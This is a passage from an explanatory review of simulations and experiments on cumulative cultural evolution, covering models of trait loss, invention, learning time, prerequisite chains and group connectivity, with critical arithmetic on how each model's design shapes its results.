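Each person's traits fitted together fairly well even when most traits in the pool were incompatible, though some conflicts always remained. When Jansson and colleagues made people much stricter about what they would copy, almost no culture survived. Choosing whom to copy worked less well than choosing what to copy, because when people judged others by all their traits, one badly fitting trait hardly affected the overall impression and could spread with the rest.

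To test how stable these cultures were, Jansson and colleagues also made two identical copies of a population and let each develop separately for 200,000 steps. When 20% of pairs of traits were compatible, the similarity between most copies hardly changed, although a few copies suddenly switched to a different set of traits. At 40%, the copies drifted apart slowly, and at 60% they diverged quickly. Jansson and colleagues compare this with Polynesian canoes, whose symbolic decorations changed faster than their functional parts. Almost all decorations are compatible with each other, while the choice of functional parts is more restricted because the canoe has to float.

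Populations that were separate from the start ended up with almost no traits in common, which Jansson and colleagues interpret as strong path dependence, where early events steer later ones. The lack of shared traits is weak evidence for this, because two random sets of 200 traits from a pool of 100,000 would share fewer than one on average. Stronger evidence is that the traits within a population fitted one another well but fitted those of another population no better than random traits would. Many different sets of traits can evidently work, and which one a population gets depends on what its members happened to learn first. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, treats path dependence as a general feature of culture, because beliefs, practices and artefacts depend on one another.

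The simulation fixes all these relationships in advance and makes them work equally in both directions. Real relationships can change as people invent new things, and many work in only one direction. For example, people need language before they can learn to read, but they can learn to speak without knowing how to read.

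## Whether retention or invention matters more: the Lewis and Laland simulation

A society may fail to build up technology because it loses too much knowledge or invents too little. To find out which matters more, Lewis and Laland put loss and three kinds of invention into one simulation and varied all four. They concluded that loss matters most by far, and took this as support for Tomasello's view that accurate copying made human culture cumulative. Their result is partly due to how they designed the simulation.

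### How the simulation works

The simulation tracks the traits of a whole population, as the rate equations do, and contains no individual people. Ten seed traits exist, and the population starts with two of them, picked at random. Then 5,000 events follow one another, and each event is one of four kinds:

- with probability r1, the population invents another seed trait
- with probability r2, it combines two of its traits into a new one
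- with probability r3, it modifies a trait to make a new version
- with probability r4, it loses a trait.

Each combination or modification adds one trait to the total, because the old traits remain. Two traits can't combine if they share a seed. For example, a trait made from seeds A and B can combine with one made from C and D, but not with one made from B and C.

Each seed has a usefulness between 0.75 and 1. A modified trait's usefulness is that of the original plus or minus a random amount, typically about 0.1. A combination's usefulness is calculated in the same way from the more useful of its two parts. New traits can therefore be worse than old ones. When a loss occurs, less useful traits are more likely to be lost, because people tend to copy successful people. A trait half as useful as another is twice as likely to be lost.

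In the main runs, the four probabilities add up to one. Lewis and Laland varied them in steps of 0.1, with r4 between 0.2 and 0.7 and the others at least 0.1. They ran each of the 56 resulting settings ten times. For each run they recorded the number of traits, their usefulness and complexity, and the number of lineages, where a lineage is all the traits made from the same seeds. They averaged these measures over the last 1,000 events and combined them into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between runs as possible, which was 67%. A high score means many traits, high complexity and high average usefulness.

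| Process | Change in score per unit of the rate | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Novel invention (r1) | −0.17 | Not significant |
| Combination (r2) | +4.3 | 30% |
| Modification (r3) | +2.6 | 10% |
| Loss (r4) | −6.7 | 75% |

The score rose sharply as r4 fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The population sometimes had no traits when r4 was above 0.5, and culture almost always built up when it was below 0.4.

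### How much the design builds in

Novel invention soon runs out of things to invent. Once the population has all ten seeds, only combination and modification can add traits, so the total changes on average by

r2 + r3 − r4

per event. Long-run growth therefore requires r2 + r3 to be greater than r4. Since r1 is at least 0.1, r2 + r3 can't exceed 0.4 when r4 is 0.5, and no setting at that loss rate can produce sustained growth. When r4 is 0.4, some settings can.

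| Loss rate (r4) | Settings tried | Settings with r2 + r3 above r4 | Most traits to expect after 5,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 20 | About 2,500 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 12 | About 1,500 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | About 500 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0 | No sustained growth |

The jump between 0.5 and 0.4 therefore results from the rates Lewis and Laland chose, and is not evidence of where a threshold might lie in a real society. Their graphs fit this arithmetic. The scale for the number of traits runs up to 2,500, and they plot two examples with the same loss rate, 0.4, but different outcomes. In one, r2 + r3 is 0.3 and the number of traits levels off. It should settle at around 40, where the population reinvents lost seeds often enough to make up the difference. In the other, r2 + r3 is 0.5 and the number climbs into the hundreds. Retention is equally good in both, so the difference in outcome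 comes from the kind of invention, as Lewis and Laland point out.

Lewis and Laland describe the growth in the second example as exponential, but that depends on how they convert events into time. The number of traits rises linearly with the number of events, by 0.1 per event. They then assume that events happen more often when there are more traits, at a rate of one per unit of time for every four traits, so the number of traits grows by 2.5% per unit of time. Combination doesn't speed up any further as the number of possible pairs rises, so the simulation lacks the runaway growth of the combination equation.

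The 75% figure for loss also depends heavily on the design. Because the rates add up to one, raising one means lowering others. Across the 56 settings, a rise of 0.1 in loss comes with an average fall of 0.033 in each of the other three rates. Growth falls by 0.167 traits per event because combination and modification drop while loss rises. A rise of 0.1 in combination lowers modification and loss by 0.033 each, but their effects on growth cancel out, so growth rises by only 0.1. Loss therefore appears to have a larger effect, even though combination, modification and loss have equal weight in r2 + r3 − r4.

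If the score had measured combination plus modification minus loss (r2 + r3 − r4), loss would have explained 76% of its variance, combination and modification 27% each, and novel invention 3%. The reported 75% for loss is almost exactly what this design would produce if a given change in loss mattered no more than the same change in combination or modification. The correlation between the rates also makes the reported shares add up to more than 100%.

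Combination and modification each add one trait, so this arithmetic doesn't explain why combination did better. The choice of measures probably explains it. Without combination there can be at most ten lineages, one per seed, but with combination there can be up to 1,023. Several other measures, such as the average number of seeds in a trait, can't rise without combination. Combination also raises complexity faster. Joining two traits of complexity 5 gives a trait of complexity 10, while modifying either one gives a trait of complexity 6.

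### Letting the rates vary independently

Lewis and Laland noticed that a low loss rate in the main runs also meant more creativity overall. They therefore ran a second set of simulations in which each rate varied independently, though over fewer values because these runs needed more computing. The four strongest effects all involved loss, either alone or in interaction with other rates. This is better evidence for the importance of retention than the 75% figure. The result makes sense because people have little time to modify a trait or combine it with another if it vanishes quickly.

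The apparent strength of each effect depends on how widely the modellers vary its rate. If human societies lost traits at similar rates but modified them at very different rates, modification would explain more of the differences between those societies. Nobody has measured these rates in real societies, so the simulation can't show which process explains most of the variation in history.

The second set of runs also weakens the claim in the paper's abstract that progress depends more on combination than on modification. When the two rates were independent, modification had the larger effect, and the interaction between the two was stronger than either alone. Each seems to make the other more productive, since modification supplies better parts to combine and a combined trait can be modified again. Even in the main runs, the most complex traits appeared when both rates were moderate.

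Modification can also protect lineages from loss. In some of the main runs, the number of lineages rose with the modification rate and fell with the rate of novel invention, even though modification never starts a lineage. A population with five versions of a lamp can forget one without losing the lineage. Some of what looks like good retention may therefore come from having many variants.

Novel invention had little effect in either set of runs, but the limit of ten seeds makes that nearly inevitable. Lewis and Laland got similar results with twenty seeds, which is to be expected, because a larger stock only takes longer to run out. With an unlimited stock, every invention would add a trait, and r1 would count as much toward the total as r2 or r3. A limited stock is still a reasonable assumption if one person can discover only so much without building on others' work. In the simulation,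 nobody can invent a complex trait from scratch either, and Lewis and Laland argue that historians of technology have found little evidence of such heroic inventors.

### Do other animals lack accurate copying or the ability to modify?

Lewis and Laland suggest that other animals lack cumulative culture because they copy inaccurately. But their simulation never sets the rates of combination and modification to zero. Without these processes, the population would never have more than ten traits, however well it retained them. Their conclusion therefore applies only to species that can already change what they learn from others.

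Whether other animals can do this is uncertain. Charbonneau (2015), in *All Innovations are Equal, but Some More than Others*, argues that researchers have dismissed the question too quickly. Many had concluded that the difference between humans and other animals must lie in copying, because evidence indicated that animals invent new behaviour about as often as humans do. But that evidence doesn't separate inventions made from scratch from changes to existing traditions. A chimpanzee that discovers how to crack nuts while playing with stones has invented something from scratch, even if others then learn it. Modification would require another chimpanzee to learn the technique and then improve it, for instance by finding that a different kind of stone works better. A species could invent twice as much as humans and still have no cumulative culture if it made all its inventions from scratch.

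Charbonneau knew of no study showing that a species could modify its traditions and yet had no cumulative culture. Without such a study, modifying traditions too little explains the difference between humans and other animals as well as copying them inaccurately does. He also argues that people can modify a complex technique because it consists of smaller tasks nested inside larger ones, so they can change one part without disturbing the rest. Animals that can't alter techniques in this way might copy them perfectly and never improve them.

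### From copying accuracy to the loss rate

More accurate copying affects the simulation only by making traits last longer, which lowers r4. Near the threshold, this supports Lewis and Laland's claim that a small improvement in copying can be enough for traits to accumulate. When r4 falls from 0.5 to 0.4, losses drop from equalling gains to two-thirds of gains. In Wakano and colleagues' model, with 100 people, raising the number of lessons per lifetime from 1.3 to 1.4 cuts losses by about three-quarters. However, once traits last for tens of thousands of generations, further improvements in accuracy hardly matter.

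Many things besides more accurate copying could lower the loss rate, r4. Lewis and Laland leave population size out of the simulation, although traits last longer in large populations. A run with a low loss rate could represent careful teachers, many careless ones, or people who keep old tools to copy. A larger population would probably also produce more inventions, which would raise the other rates.

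Better copying might even reduce modification, since in Henrich's model a population that copied perfectly would never improve. Lewis and Laland vary the loss and modification rates separately, which suits deliberate improvements but not lucky copying mistakes. But their simulation may understate the damage from loss, because each loss removes only one trait, and a combination survives even if the traits it combines are lost. If losing bronze also meant losing every tool made from it, retention would matter more.

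A simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* models fidelity directly, along with the evolution of brain size and of reliance on social learning. It also has a fidelity threshold, which depends on how the population starts. When social learning was already widespread, large brains and social learning evolved under many conditions once fidelity was above 0.85. When most individuals initially learned for themselves, a more plausible starting point, fidelity had to be close to 100%. These figures may be too high, because the model's assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to social learning. They also don't isolate the fidelity needed for culture to accumulate, because a species must first come to depend on social learning.

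### When forgetting helps

In Lewis and Laland's simulation, keeping more traits has a drawback. When modification is frequent and loss is rare, poor versions build up alongside good ones, and the least useful traits in the population are very bad. Lewis and Laland compare this to the harmful traditions that persist in many human societies. However, old traits never interfere with new ones in their simulation, so the poor versions don't slow accumulation.

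In *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?*, Winters (2020) modelled 100 people who each have a problem, written as a string of As and Bs, and try to find a matching string as the solution. For the problem ABAA, the solution ABAB is better than BBBA because it is one change away from matching, not two. Each person can remember four solutions and has ten attempts to find a better one. Depending on the version of the model, people improve their solution one letter at a time, paste remembered solutions together, or do both. They then look for a problem longer than their current solution, and their children inherit the problem and the remembered solutions. Winters set the chance that a child loses all the solutions at 0%, 50% or 100%, and measured the longest problem anyone was working on over 2,000 generations.

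| Chance of losing the solutions | One-letter changes only | Pasting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Slow growth that gradually weakens | No growth | Slow growth, much as with one-letter changes |
| 50% | Little growth | Large gains, in bursts | The largest gains, in bursts |
| 100% | No growth | Growth up to a ceiling | Growth up to a ceiling |

People who could make only small changes did best when they inherited everything, as Lewis and Laland's result would suggest, but people who could combine solutions did best when half of the children inherited nothing. According to Winters, inherited solutions that are good enough keep people searching near what they already know, and losing some of these solutions frees people to make larger jumps. But when every child inherited nothing, people kept reinventing the same solutions and eventually stopped making progress.

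The spread of writing gives some idea of how this could work outside the model. Winters notes that groups without writing could take up the idea from their neighbours and create their own system without copying the neighbours' signs accurately. They did need to keep the knowledge that signs can record speech, which is also a form of retention.

A 50% chance of losing all solutions is extreme, since fewer than one line of descent in a thousand would keep its solutions for ten generations. But forgetting does less harm in this model than it would in most crafts, because children who lose the solutions still inherit the problem, and Winters measured the length of the problem. People can also move on to a longer problem with an imperfect solution, so a longer problem isn't necessarily better solved. Winters tested only three levels of loss, so there is no way to tell whether the best amount of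 forgetting is 50% or 5%. The published graphs show just one run for each combination of settings, so some of the differences could be due to luck.

In both Winters's model and Lewis and Laland's, complete loss prevents lasting growth, and so does relying only on inventions from scratch. In Winters's model, relying only on combinations of perfectly preserved solutions also prevents it. Their disagreement is limited to whether an old solution can hold people back. If people can simply ignore an outdated technique, remembering it does no harm. If it takes up limited memory or discourages them from trying something else, some forgetting may help.

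### When culture has to pay for itself

Lewis and Laland's simulation is a clear example of the bias toward endless growth that Winters and Charbonneau criticise, because 2,500 traits need no more upkeep than ten, and the number grows without limit as soon as r2 + r3 exceeds r4. Winters and Charbonneau's own model makes a society pay for any mismatch between its culture and its needs, each written as a string of digits. If c is the length of the culture string, s the length of the needs string and E the match between them, the society's resources are

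R = sE − c(1 − E)

When both strings are 100 digits long, a 90% match yields 80 units, a 60% match yields 20 and a 50% match yields none. A society uses one unit for each attempted change to either string. It always adopts a change that improves the match, and adopts other changes with a fixed probability, which can differ between culture and needs. Societies start with two digits in each string and a reserve of 100 units.

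About 98% of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When societies adopted nearly every change, culture and needs drifted apart and they all failed. In the most successful setting, societies accepted 5% of unhelpful changes to culture and 20% of unhelpful changes to needs, but only about 11% of runs lasted the full 10,000 steps. Societies survived longest on average when they accepted 1% of unhelpful changes to each, but many got stuck with strings of about 11 digits because, once culture and needs fit closely, almost any change made the match worse.

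Rapid growth began when occasional unhelpful changes disturbed the match and selection then repaired it. There are more ways to lengthen a string than to alter or shorten it, so the repairs tended to add digits. Meeting longer needs brought in more resources, which allowed more attempts, and growth accelerated.

The 98% figure is an average over every setting tried, including many in which societies adopted changes almost at random, so a different range of settings would give a different figure. The model also has its own assumption in favour of growth, because each new digit in the needs string raises the maximum a society can earn by one unit. Winters and Charbonneau acknowledge that new needs don't always bring more resources. If each new need brought less than the one before, growth might stall even in the runs that escaped.

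The model has no teachers or pupils, so it doesn't test whether accurate copying matters more than invention. A useful part of the culture disappears only when the society adopts a change that removes it, and dropping a part can be an improvement. Lewis and Laland count every disappearance as a loss, even when nobody needs the part any more.

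## Prerequisites, learning time and what each generation can inherit

Lewis and Laland's simulation has no learners, so keeping a trait takes no time. Real people start life knowing nothing and often have to learn skills in a certain order, such as subtraction before long division. The prerequisite depth of a skill is the number of earlier skills that must be acquired, one after another, before anyone can learn or invent it.

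Suppose a skill has a prerequisite depth of 50, and each attempt to learn an earlier skill succeeds with probability p. A learner who gets one attempt at each has a p⁵⁰ chance of learning all 50, and more attempts raise that chance.

| p | One attempt at each step | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 13% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
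| 0.999 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With one attempt per step, about one learner in 13 learns all 50 steps at p = 0.95. The earlier rule that pn must exceed 1 also applies to the whole chain, with p⁵⁰ in place of p. If learners have to get the whole chain from one teacher at a time, each needs about 13 cultural parents for the chain to persist, compared with two at p = 0.99.

A learner who gets stuck at the 31st skill still has the first 30, so failing partway does less harm here than in a craft where one mistake ruins the product. With one attempt per skill, learners master an average of about 17.5 of the 50 skills at p = 0.95 and about 39 at p = 0.99.

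Learners who can keep trying until they succeed will eventually learn the whole chain, after about 53 attempts on average at p = 0.95 and 100 at p = 0.5. Poor copying then delays them without reducing what they eventually learn, provided they notice their failures and still have access to someone who can teach them. Prerequisites help learners notice failures, since a pupil who is weak at subtraction soon gets wrong answers in long division.

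### Teaching the missing step

A learner may also waste time on lessons they aren't ready for. Mark Madsen and Carl Lipo modelled this problem in *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*. They arranged traits in trees, with basic skills at the root and more specialised ones further along the branches. Simulated people on a grid learn from their neighbours, more often from those who already share many of their traits. Each learner picks a trait that the neighbour has and the learner lacks, and acquires it if they have the prerequisites. If they don't, the neighbour teaches them the most basic missing prerequisite with a fixed probability, and otherwise they learn nothing.

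When this probability was low, people's knowledge barely deepened from its starting level. Once it reached about 40%, average depth levelled off at just over three-quarters of the maximum. More teaching also made people's knowledge more varied. At a probability of 10%, most populations in the smallest set of trees ended up with everyone sharing one or a few combinations of traits, while at higher probabilities many people had combinations of their own. Without some individual discovery, every population became uniform.

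Teaching in this model changes which lesson the learner gets, not how accurately the learner copies. A learner who keeps aiming too high needs 20 meetings on average to get each missing prerequisite when each meeting has a 5% chance of supplying one, but only two or three when the chance is 40%. This is a plausible account of what a good teacher does, but we can't learn much from it about long chains because the trees are shallow. Even in the largest set, which contains 62,496 traits, no trait has more than five prerequisites. People who discover a trait by themselves also get all its prerequisites at once, which makes traits with many prerequisites easier to acquire than they would be in reality.

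### When learning takes a lifetime

Even with perfect teaching, a longer chain of prerequisites takes longer to learn. Mesoudi argues that this could eventually stop culture from accumulating. If each generation adds more for the next to learn, people could in time spend their whole lives learning what earlier generations already knew. British children learn arithmetic at 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus at 16 to 18. Those who go on to measure theory, which dates from around 1900, reach it at 22 at the earliest.

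Mesoudi first added this idea to Henrich's equation. Henrich subtracts the same amount, α, from skill in every generation, however advanced the skill is. Mesoudi makes the subtraction proportional to the average skill of the previous generation, z, so that

Δz = −αz + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill now rises until the two terms are equal, at

z_max = (β/α)(0.577 + ln N)

With Henrich's values of N = 100, α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, skill in his original equation rises by 0.06 per generation forever. In the modified version, it levels off at 1.3 and gets about nine-tenths of the way there in ten generations. Halving α would double this ceiling, and so would increasing the population from 100 to nearly 18,000.

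The modified equation has no critical population size. If the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 800, the ceiling drops by 20% and skill settles at the new level. In Henrich's version, a skill that 800 people can't sustain keeps declining. The modified result fits Andersson and Read's suggestion that a declining craft may become easier to learn until the remaining people can maintain it.

Mesoudi's second model follows separate traits. Each person has a lifetime budget of effort, B. They copy what the previous generation knew, one level after another, at a cost of c_s per trait, and spend whatever is left on attempts to invent the next level, at c_i per attempt. (Mesoudi writes the budget as λ, the letter used here for the loss rate.) Accumulation stops when people who have learned everything can no longer afford an attempt at something new. The number of traits at that point is about

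s_max = (B − c_i)/c_s

In his main simulations B is 1,000, c_i is 10 and c_s is 5, which gives 198. A person who copies 198 traits has used 990 units and has 10 left for one last attempt. Roughly half of all attempts fail. If exactly half do, a typical line of teachers and pupils progresses as follows.

| Generation | Share of effort spent on learning | Attempts at something new | Traits known at the end |
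|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 25% | 75 | 88 |
| 3 | 44% | 56 | 116 |
| 5 | 68% | 32 | 153 |
| 10 | 92% | 8 | 189 |

No trait is ever lost here and copying is perfect, so this plateau has a different cause from the one at γ/λ. People stop adding to what they know because they run out of time.

Population size can't raise the limit set by learning time, because each person has only one lifetime. A larger population did improve the quality of the traits in Mesoudi's simulations, because each level had 100 possible versions and a larger group was more likely to find the best one. Quality stopped improving with population size at about 100 people when learners copied the best version at each level, and at about 1,000 when they copied everything from the most successful person.

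People who copied one successful person copied that person's weaker traits along with the good ones, and once later traits depended on the weak ones, nobody could improve them. Mesoudi mentions Newton's alchemy as the kind of idea that might spread this way. Making invention faster could therefore lower the final quality of the culture, because the most successful person then had time to invent several traits, some of them poor.

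### Raising the ceiling

In Mesoudi's formula, the maximum number of traits depends much more on the effort needed to learn a trait (c_s) than on the effort needed to invent one. Halving c_s from 5 to 2.5 raises the maximum from 198 to 396, about as much as doubling the lifetime budget would. Halving the effort needed for invention raises it only to 199, although people reach that maximum sooner.

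Mesoudi also let both costs fall as culture grew, to represent how schools, printing and the internet make learning easier and how new techniques make invention easier. Chemists, for example, can take a reaction that produced one new substance and apply it to whole classes of others. He started with much higher costs, 100 to learn a trait and 200 to attempt an invention, so by his formula people could at first learn only eight traits. Culture grew slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off, following the S-shaped curve that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had predicted for scientific knowledge.

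The second plateau exists because Mesoudi assumed that neither cost could fall below one unit, which puts the new ceiling at 999 traits for a budget of 1,000. He set this minimum because accumulation would otherwise continue forever. He also acknowledges that it is questionable to assume that the culture being learned is what makes learning easier, since the printing press made mathematics easier to learn but was not a product of 15th-century mathematics.

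André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, describe the same ceiling with a short story by Dino Buzzati, in which workers build the Eiffel Tower higher and higher until climbing up and down takes the whole working day. Their own model adds that knowledge can lift the ceiling even if it has nothing to do with learning, as long as it frees time. A better plough gives a farmer's children more years at school. In Mesoudi's terms, suppose each trait saves the next generation b units of effort. The ceiling becomes

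s_max = (B − c_i)/(c_s − b)

With b = 2, the ceiling rises from 198 to 330. If each trait saves at least as much effort as it takes to learn, there is no ceiling. André and Baumard think this explains why unrelated fields often flourish or stagnate together, since they all depend on the same supply of free time.

Division of labour also lets a group know more traits. If ten people learn the same 100 basic traits and each then learns a different 98, they know 1,080 traits between them, though each knows only 198. Mesoudi notes that his model leaves this out because it has only one line of traits. But specialising doesn't let anyone follow a single line further than 198 steps, so it raises the total number of traits much more than it extends any one line.

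How steeply the ceiling rises depends on an assumption about learning. Mesoudi gives every trait the same cost. Kobayashi, Wakano and Ohtsuki, in *A paradox of cumulative culture*, instead assume that people learn faster when there is more left to learn, so that covering half the distance to a teacher's level takes the same time however much the teacher knows. They cite a study of a Mayan farming village, where children's knowledge of plants grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Under this assumption, a society that divided its time in the best possible way between copying, discovery and raising children would reach a level of

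e^(k−2)/k

where k, which must be at least 2, is the speed of learning from others and 1 is what a person could discover alone in a lifetime. The level is 4 at k = 5 and 298 at k = 10. Doubling the speed of learning thus raises the ceiling 74-fold, whereas in Mesoudi's formula it only doubles it. Nobody has shown which assumption is closer to the truth for advanced knowledge. It seems unlikely, though, that a student could learn half of modern mathematics as quickly as half of what Newton knew.

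Kobayashi and colleagues also question whether people would use their time this way. Someone who spends less time learning and more time raising children still benefits from what others discover, so natural selection can favour less learning. At k = 10, a society does best when its members spend 90% of their lives learning. If 1% of learners have a teacher other than their parent, natural selection reduces this share to 65%, and the level of culture falls from 298 to 25. If 10% do, the level falls to about 4. Surveys of traditional societies find much more learning from non-parents than that, so the model predicts far less culture than people actually have. It must be missing something, perhaps a benefit to skilled people that others can't share.

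*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2025) also builds on Mesoudi's model, adding an algorithm that people can learn from. The algorithm, which represents search engines, recommender systems and large language models, has access to every trait anyone has invented and recommends the best one at the level a person is ready for. Learning from it takes 1 unit, compared with 5 for copying another person and 10 for attempting an invention. The more people relied on the algorithm, the more advanced their traits became, but the total value of their traits was highest when they learned partly from the algorithm and partly from each other. When each person had only one contact on average, the best share for the algorithm was about 70%.

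### Limits on what people can think of

Making traits easier to learn wouldn't help a population accumulate more of them if the human mind could hold only certain traits. In *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity*, Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues (2016) gave their simulated populations a fixed number of possible traits, M, to represent limited cognitive capacity. The number of traits in the population at first rose roughly in line with population size, then levelled off at M. Each person had about one new idea per generation, so a population of 250 would quickly exhaust 50 possible traits.

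Fogarty and colleagues compare M with Mesoudi's budget, but people can get around a limited budget by specialising or learning faster, and neither helps once a population has every trait its members are capable of having. Population size should matter most where M is large and the population is small, which Fogarty and colleagues suggest was the case for early modern humans. They also suggest that Neanderthals may have had a low M, which would explain why their technology changed slowly. They admit that Neanderthals' cognitive capacity is very hard to assess, and without an estimate of it, a low M could explain any slow-changing toolkit.

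In a version of the model without the limit M, two populations of equal size could have different numbers of traits because of their past. A simulated group grew from 30 people to 530 and then shrank back to 30, taking about 14 generations each way. When learners could copy from two people and each trait had a 70% chance of being passed on, the number of traits could keep rising even as the group shrank. The group then ended with many more traits than one that had always had 30 people. When the chance was 50%, the group lost traits as it shrank. A survey of toolkits that compares only present-day populations could miss such effects.

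### Inventions that change the rate of loss

Some inventions change the conditions under which all the others accumulate. In *Game-Changing Innovations*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman modelled two kinds. One, such as a new farming technique, increases the food supply and therefore the population. The other, such as writing or a reliable way to memorise oral traditions, makes knowledge less likely to disappear.

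Their model assumes that each large invention is less likely to disappear in a larger population. If each of N people has a chance P of making such an invention in a given period, and each existing one has a chance m/N of disappearing, the number settles at

PN²/m

This is the basic balance, γ/λ, with population size affecting both gains and losses. In the simulations, a new source of food multiplied the population by 1.2 to 1.6, which raised the balance by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. An invention like writing cut the loss rate by 10% to 50%, raising the balance by a factor of 1.1 to 2. After either kind of invention, the number of tools climbed quickly toward its new level and stayed there until the next large invention. Each large invention also made a set of smaller ones possible, which produced smaller bursts in between. Losing a large invention meant losing the smaller ones that depended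 on it.

A sudden burst of new tools therefore doesn't show that people had become more intelligent. But Kolodny and colleagues chose the sizes of these effects to make their graphs easy to read. The same settings could also produce either clear steps or fairly smooth growth, depending on chance. Gaps in the archaeological record can also make gradual change look sudden.

If a society lost writing, its stock of traits would shrink slowly. A society that gains 2 traits a year and loses 0.5% of its stock levels off at 400 traits. If losing writing returns the loss rate to 1%, the stock will eventually fall to 200, but it shrinks by only about two traits in the first year and is still about 356 after 25 years. Kolodny and colleagues think such a loss could easily go unnoticed, especially if only a few people could write. A society that forgot how to grow its main crop would notice within a generation,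 when someone might still remember enough to revive it.

Writing and printing can reduce the loss of techniques, because a book can preserve a technique after the last person who knew it has died. A book doesn't by itself shorten the time a reader needs to understand the technique, but printing may do so by giving more people access to good explanations. Of these two effects, only shorter learning time raises Mesoudi's ceiling. A society could therefore lose no techniques and still reach a point where nobody had time to learn enough to add new ones.

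### Learning order and discovery order

Mesoudi's ceiling depends on the assumption that each person has to learn what earlier generations learned, in the same order. In mathematics, the order of learning does closely match the order of discovery, but learners can skip a good deal. The Babylonians counted in base 60, and schoolchildren today learn base 10 without first learning base 60. Astronomers needed a telescope to discover Jupiter's large moons, but a student can learn about the moons without knowing how to make a lens. Students sometimes learn ideas in the reverse order. Many calculus courses start with limits, which mathematicians defined rigorously only in the 19th century, long after Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

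The order in which people must learn things determines how long they take to reach the frontier, and better explanations can shorten that time. Suppose a field has made 200 successive discoveries, but a newcomer needs to understand only 50 of them to work on the next. If each takes 5 units to learn, as in Mesoudi's model, learning all 200 would use up the entire budget of 1,000, while learning 50 would leave three-quarters of it for new work. If a field keeps replacing old ideas with simpler and more general ones, its ceiling may keep rising.

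The order in which things can be discovered would limit the pace of progress even if learning took no time at all. If each of those 200 discoveries was impossible without the one before, and each took five years, the series took 1,000 years. A textbook that teaches the series in a month can speed up the next discovery only by giving more people a chance to work on it.

The two limits are often hard to tell apart in historical records because both slow progress as knowledge grows. The economist Benjamin Jones's study of 294 Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, which Mesoudi cites, offers one way to separate them. The age at which they were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. The change came at the start of their careers, while the decline after 40 was the same in both years. Harder discoveries alone would be expected to affect people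 of all ages. The average age at which Nobel winners received their doctorates also rose by four years over the century. This suggests that learning took longer, at least among the most successful scientists.

Mesoudi also cites a fall in patents per researcher in the late 20th century, when research spending was rising. That could mean researchers needed more training before they could invent anything, or that the remaining inventions were harder to find.

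## Why copying everything from everyone can slow discovery

In most of the models so far, a society does better when its members copy more accurately or can learn from more people, because fewer skills disappear. But when people all copy the best solution they can find, they end up knowing the same things and have less to combine, so the group can run out of new inventions even if it loses no skills.

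### An experiment with two paths

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with 144 students in Montpellier, who played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 trials to improve a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients, with six to choose from at the start. After every trial, players saw the mixtures and scores of the people they were connected to. Each player's pay depended on their own scores.

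Two of the 56 possible mixtures gave the player a new ingredient, either A1 or B1. Mixtures containing A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those containing B1 could lead to B2 and then B3, with higher scores at each step. The next step required both A3 and B3, so a group that had explored only one path could not take it.

In twelve of the groups, each player saw the results of the other five. Each of the other twelve groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players took turns visiting another pair for three trials before returning to their own.

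| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0% | 58% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them. If the connections had made no difference, the chance of all seven being in the same condition would have been about 1 in 220.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so each advance quickly helped everyone. This quick copying also drew everyone onto the same path, and exploring the other path meant going back to lower scores. On average, these groups found their best solution after only 35 trials.

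Splitting a group doesn't guarantee variety. If each of three pairs is equally likely to start on either path, all three will choose the same one a quarter of the time. This happened in three of the twelve groups. With five pairs, the chance would be 1 in 16. In two groups, pairs that had started on different paths converged after one of them saw a better solution during a visit.

The game favoured divided groups, because it required both paths and copying was so easy that small groups were unlikely to lose anything. In a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts, better-connected groups did better, even though the task also had many mediocre solutions where a group could get stuck. Derex and Boyd point out that players in that experiment could search any point on a map at any time. Early convergence does more harm when an invention can't be made until someone has developed the steps before it.

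### Balancing variety against loss

Outside the laboratory, small groups forget things. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, added copying errors in a simulation of 600 people. Its technology is a branching tree. People start with nothing and can invent A or B, then A leads to AA or AB, B leads to BA or BB, and so on. An item's complexity is the number of letters in its name. In each time step:

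- each person has a 0.5% chance of inventing something, always by extending the most complex item they know
- everyone copies the items known in their own subgroup, with errors
- each person has a 1% chance of visiting another subgroup for the next step, taking everything they know with them.

A copying error turns an item into a simpler version of itself. The number of letters lost is random, as if each letter had a 20% chance of disappearing. A learner therefore copies a three-letter item intact 51% of the time, but a 15-letter item only 3.5% of the time. If 600 people try to copy the 15-letter item, about 21 succeed, compared with about two if 60 try. If only ten try, there is a 70% chance that nobody succeeds.

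In the model, to extend an item of complexity C, a person must know at least C^r different items, where r measures how much invention depends on variety.

| Complexity of the item | Items needed at r = 1 | At r = 1.3 | At r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 15 | 34 | 76 |

Someone who knows a ten-letter item also knows the nine simpler items it grew from, and these ten are enough at r = 1. At r = 1.3 they also need about ten items from other branches, and at r = 1.6 about thirty. The same rule limits how complex an item they can learn.

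Derex and colleagues compared one undivided population with 5, 10 and 60 equal subgroups.

| r | Number of subgroups that reached the highest complexity | People in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 600 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 120 |
| 1.6 | 10 | 60 |

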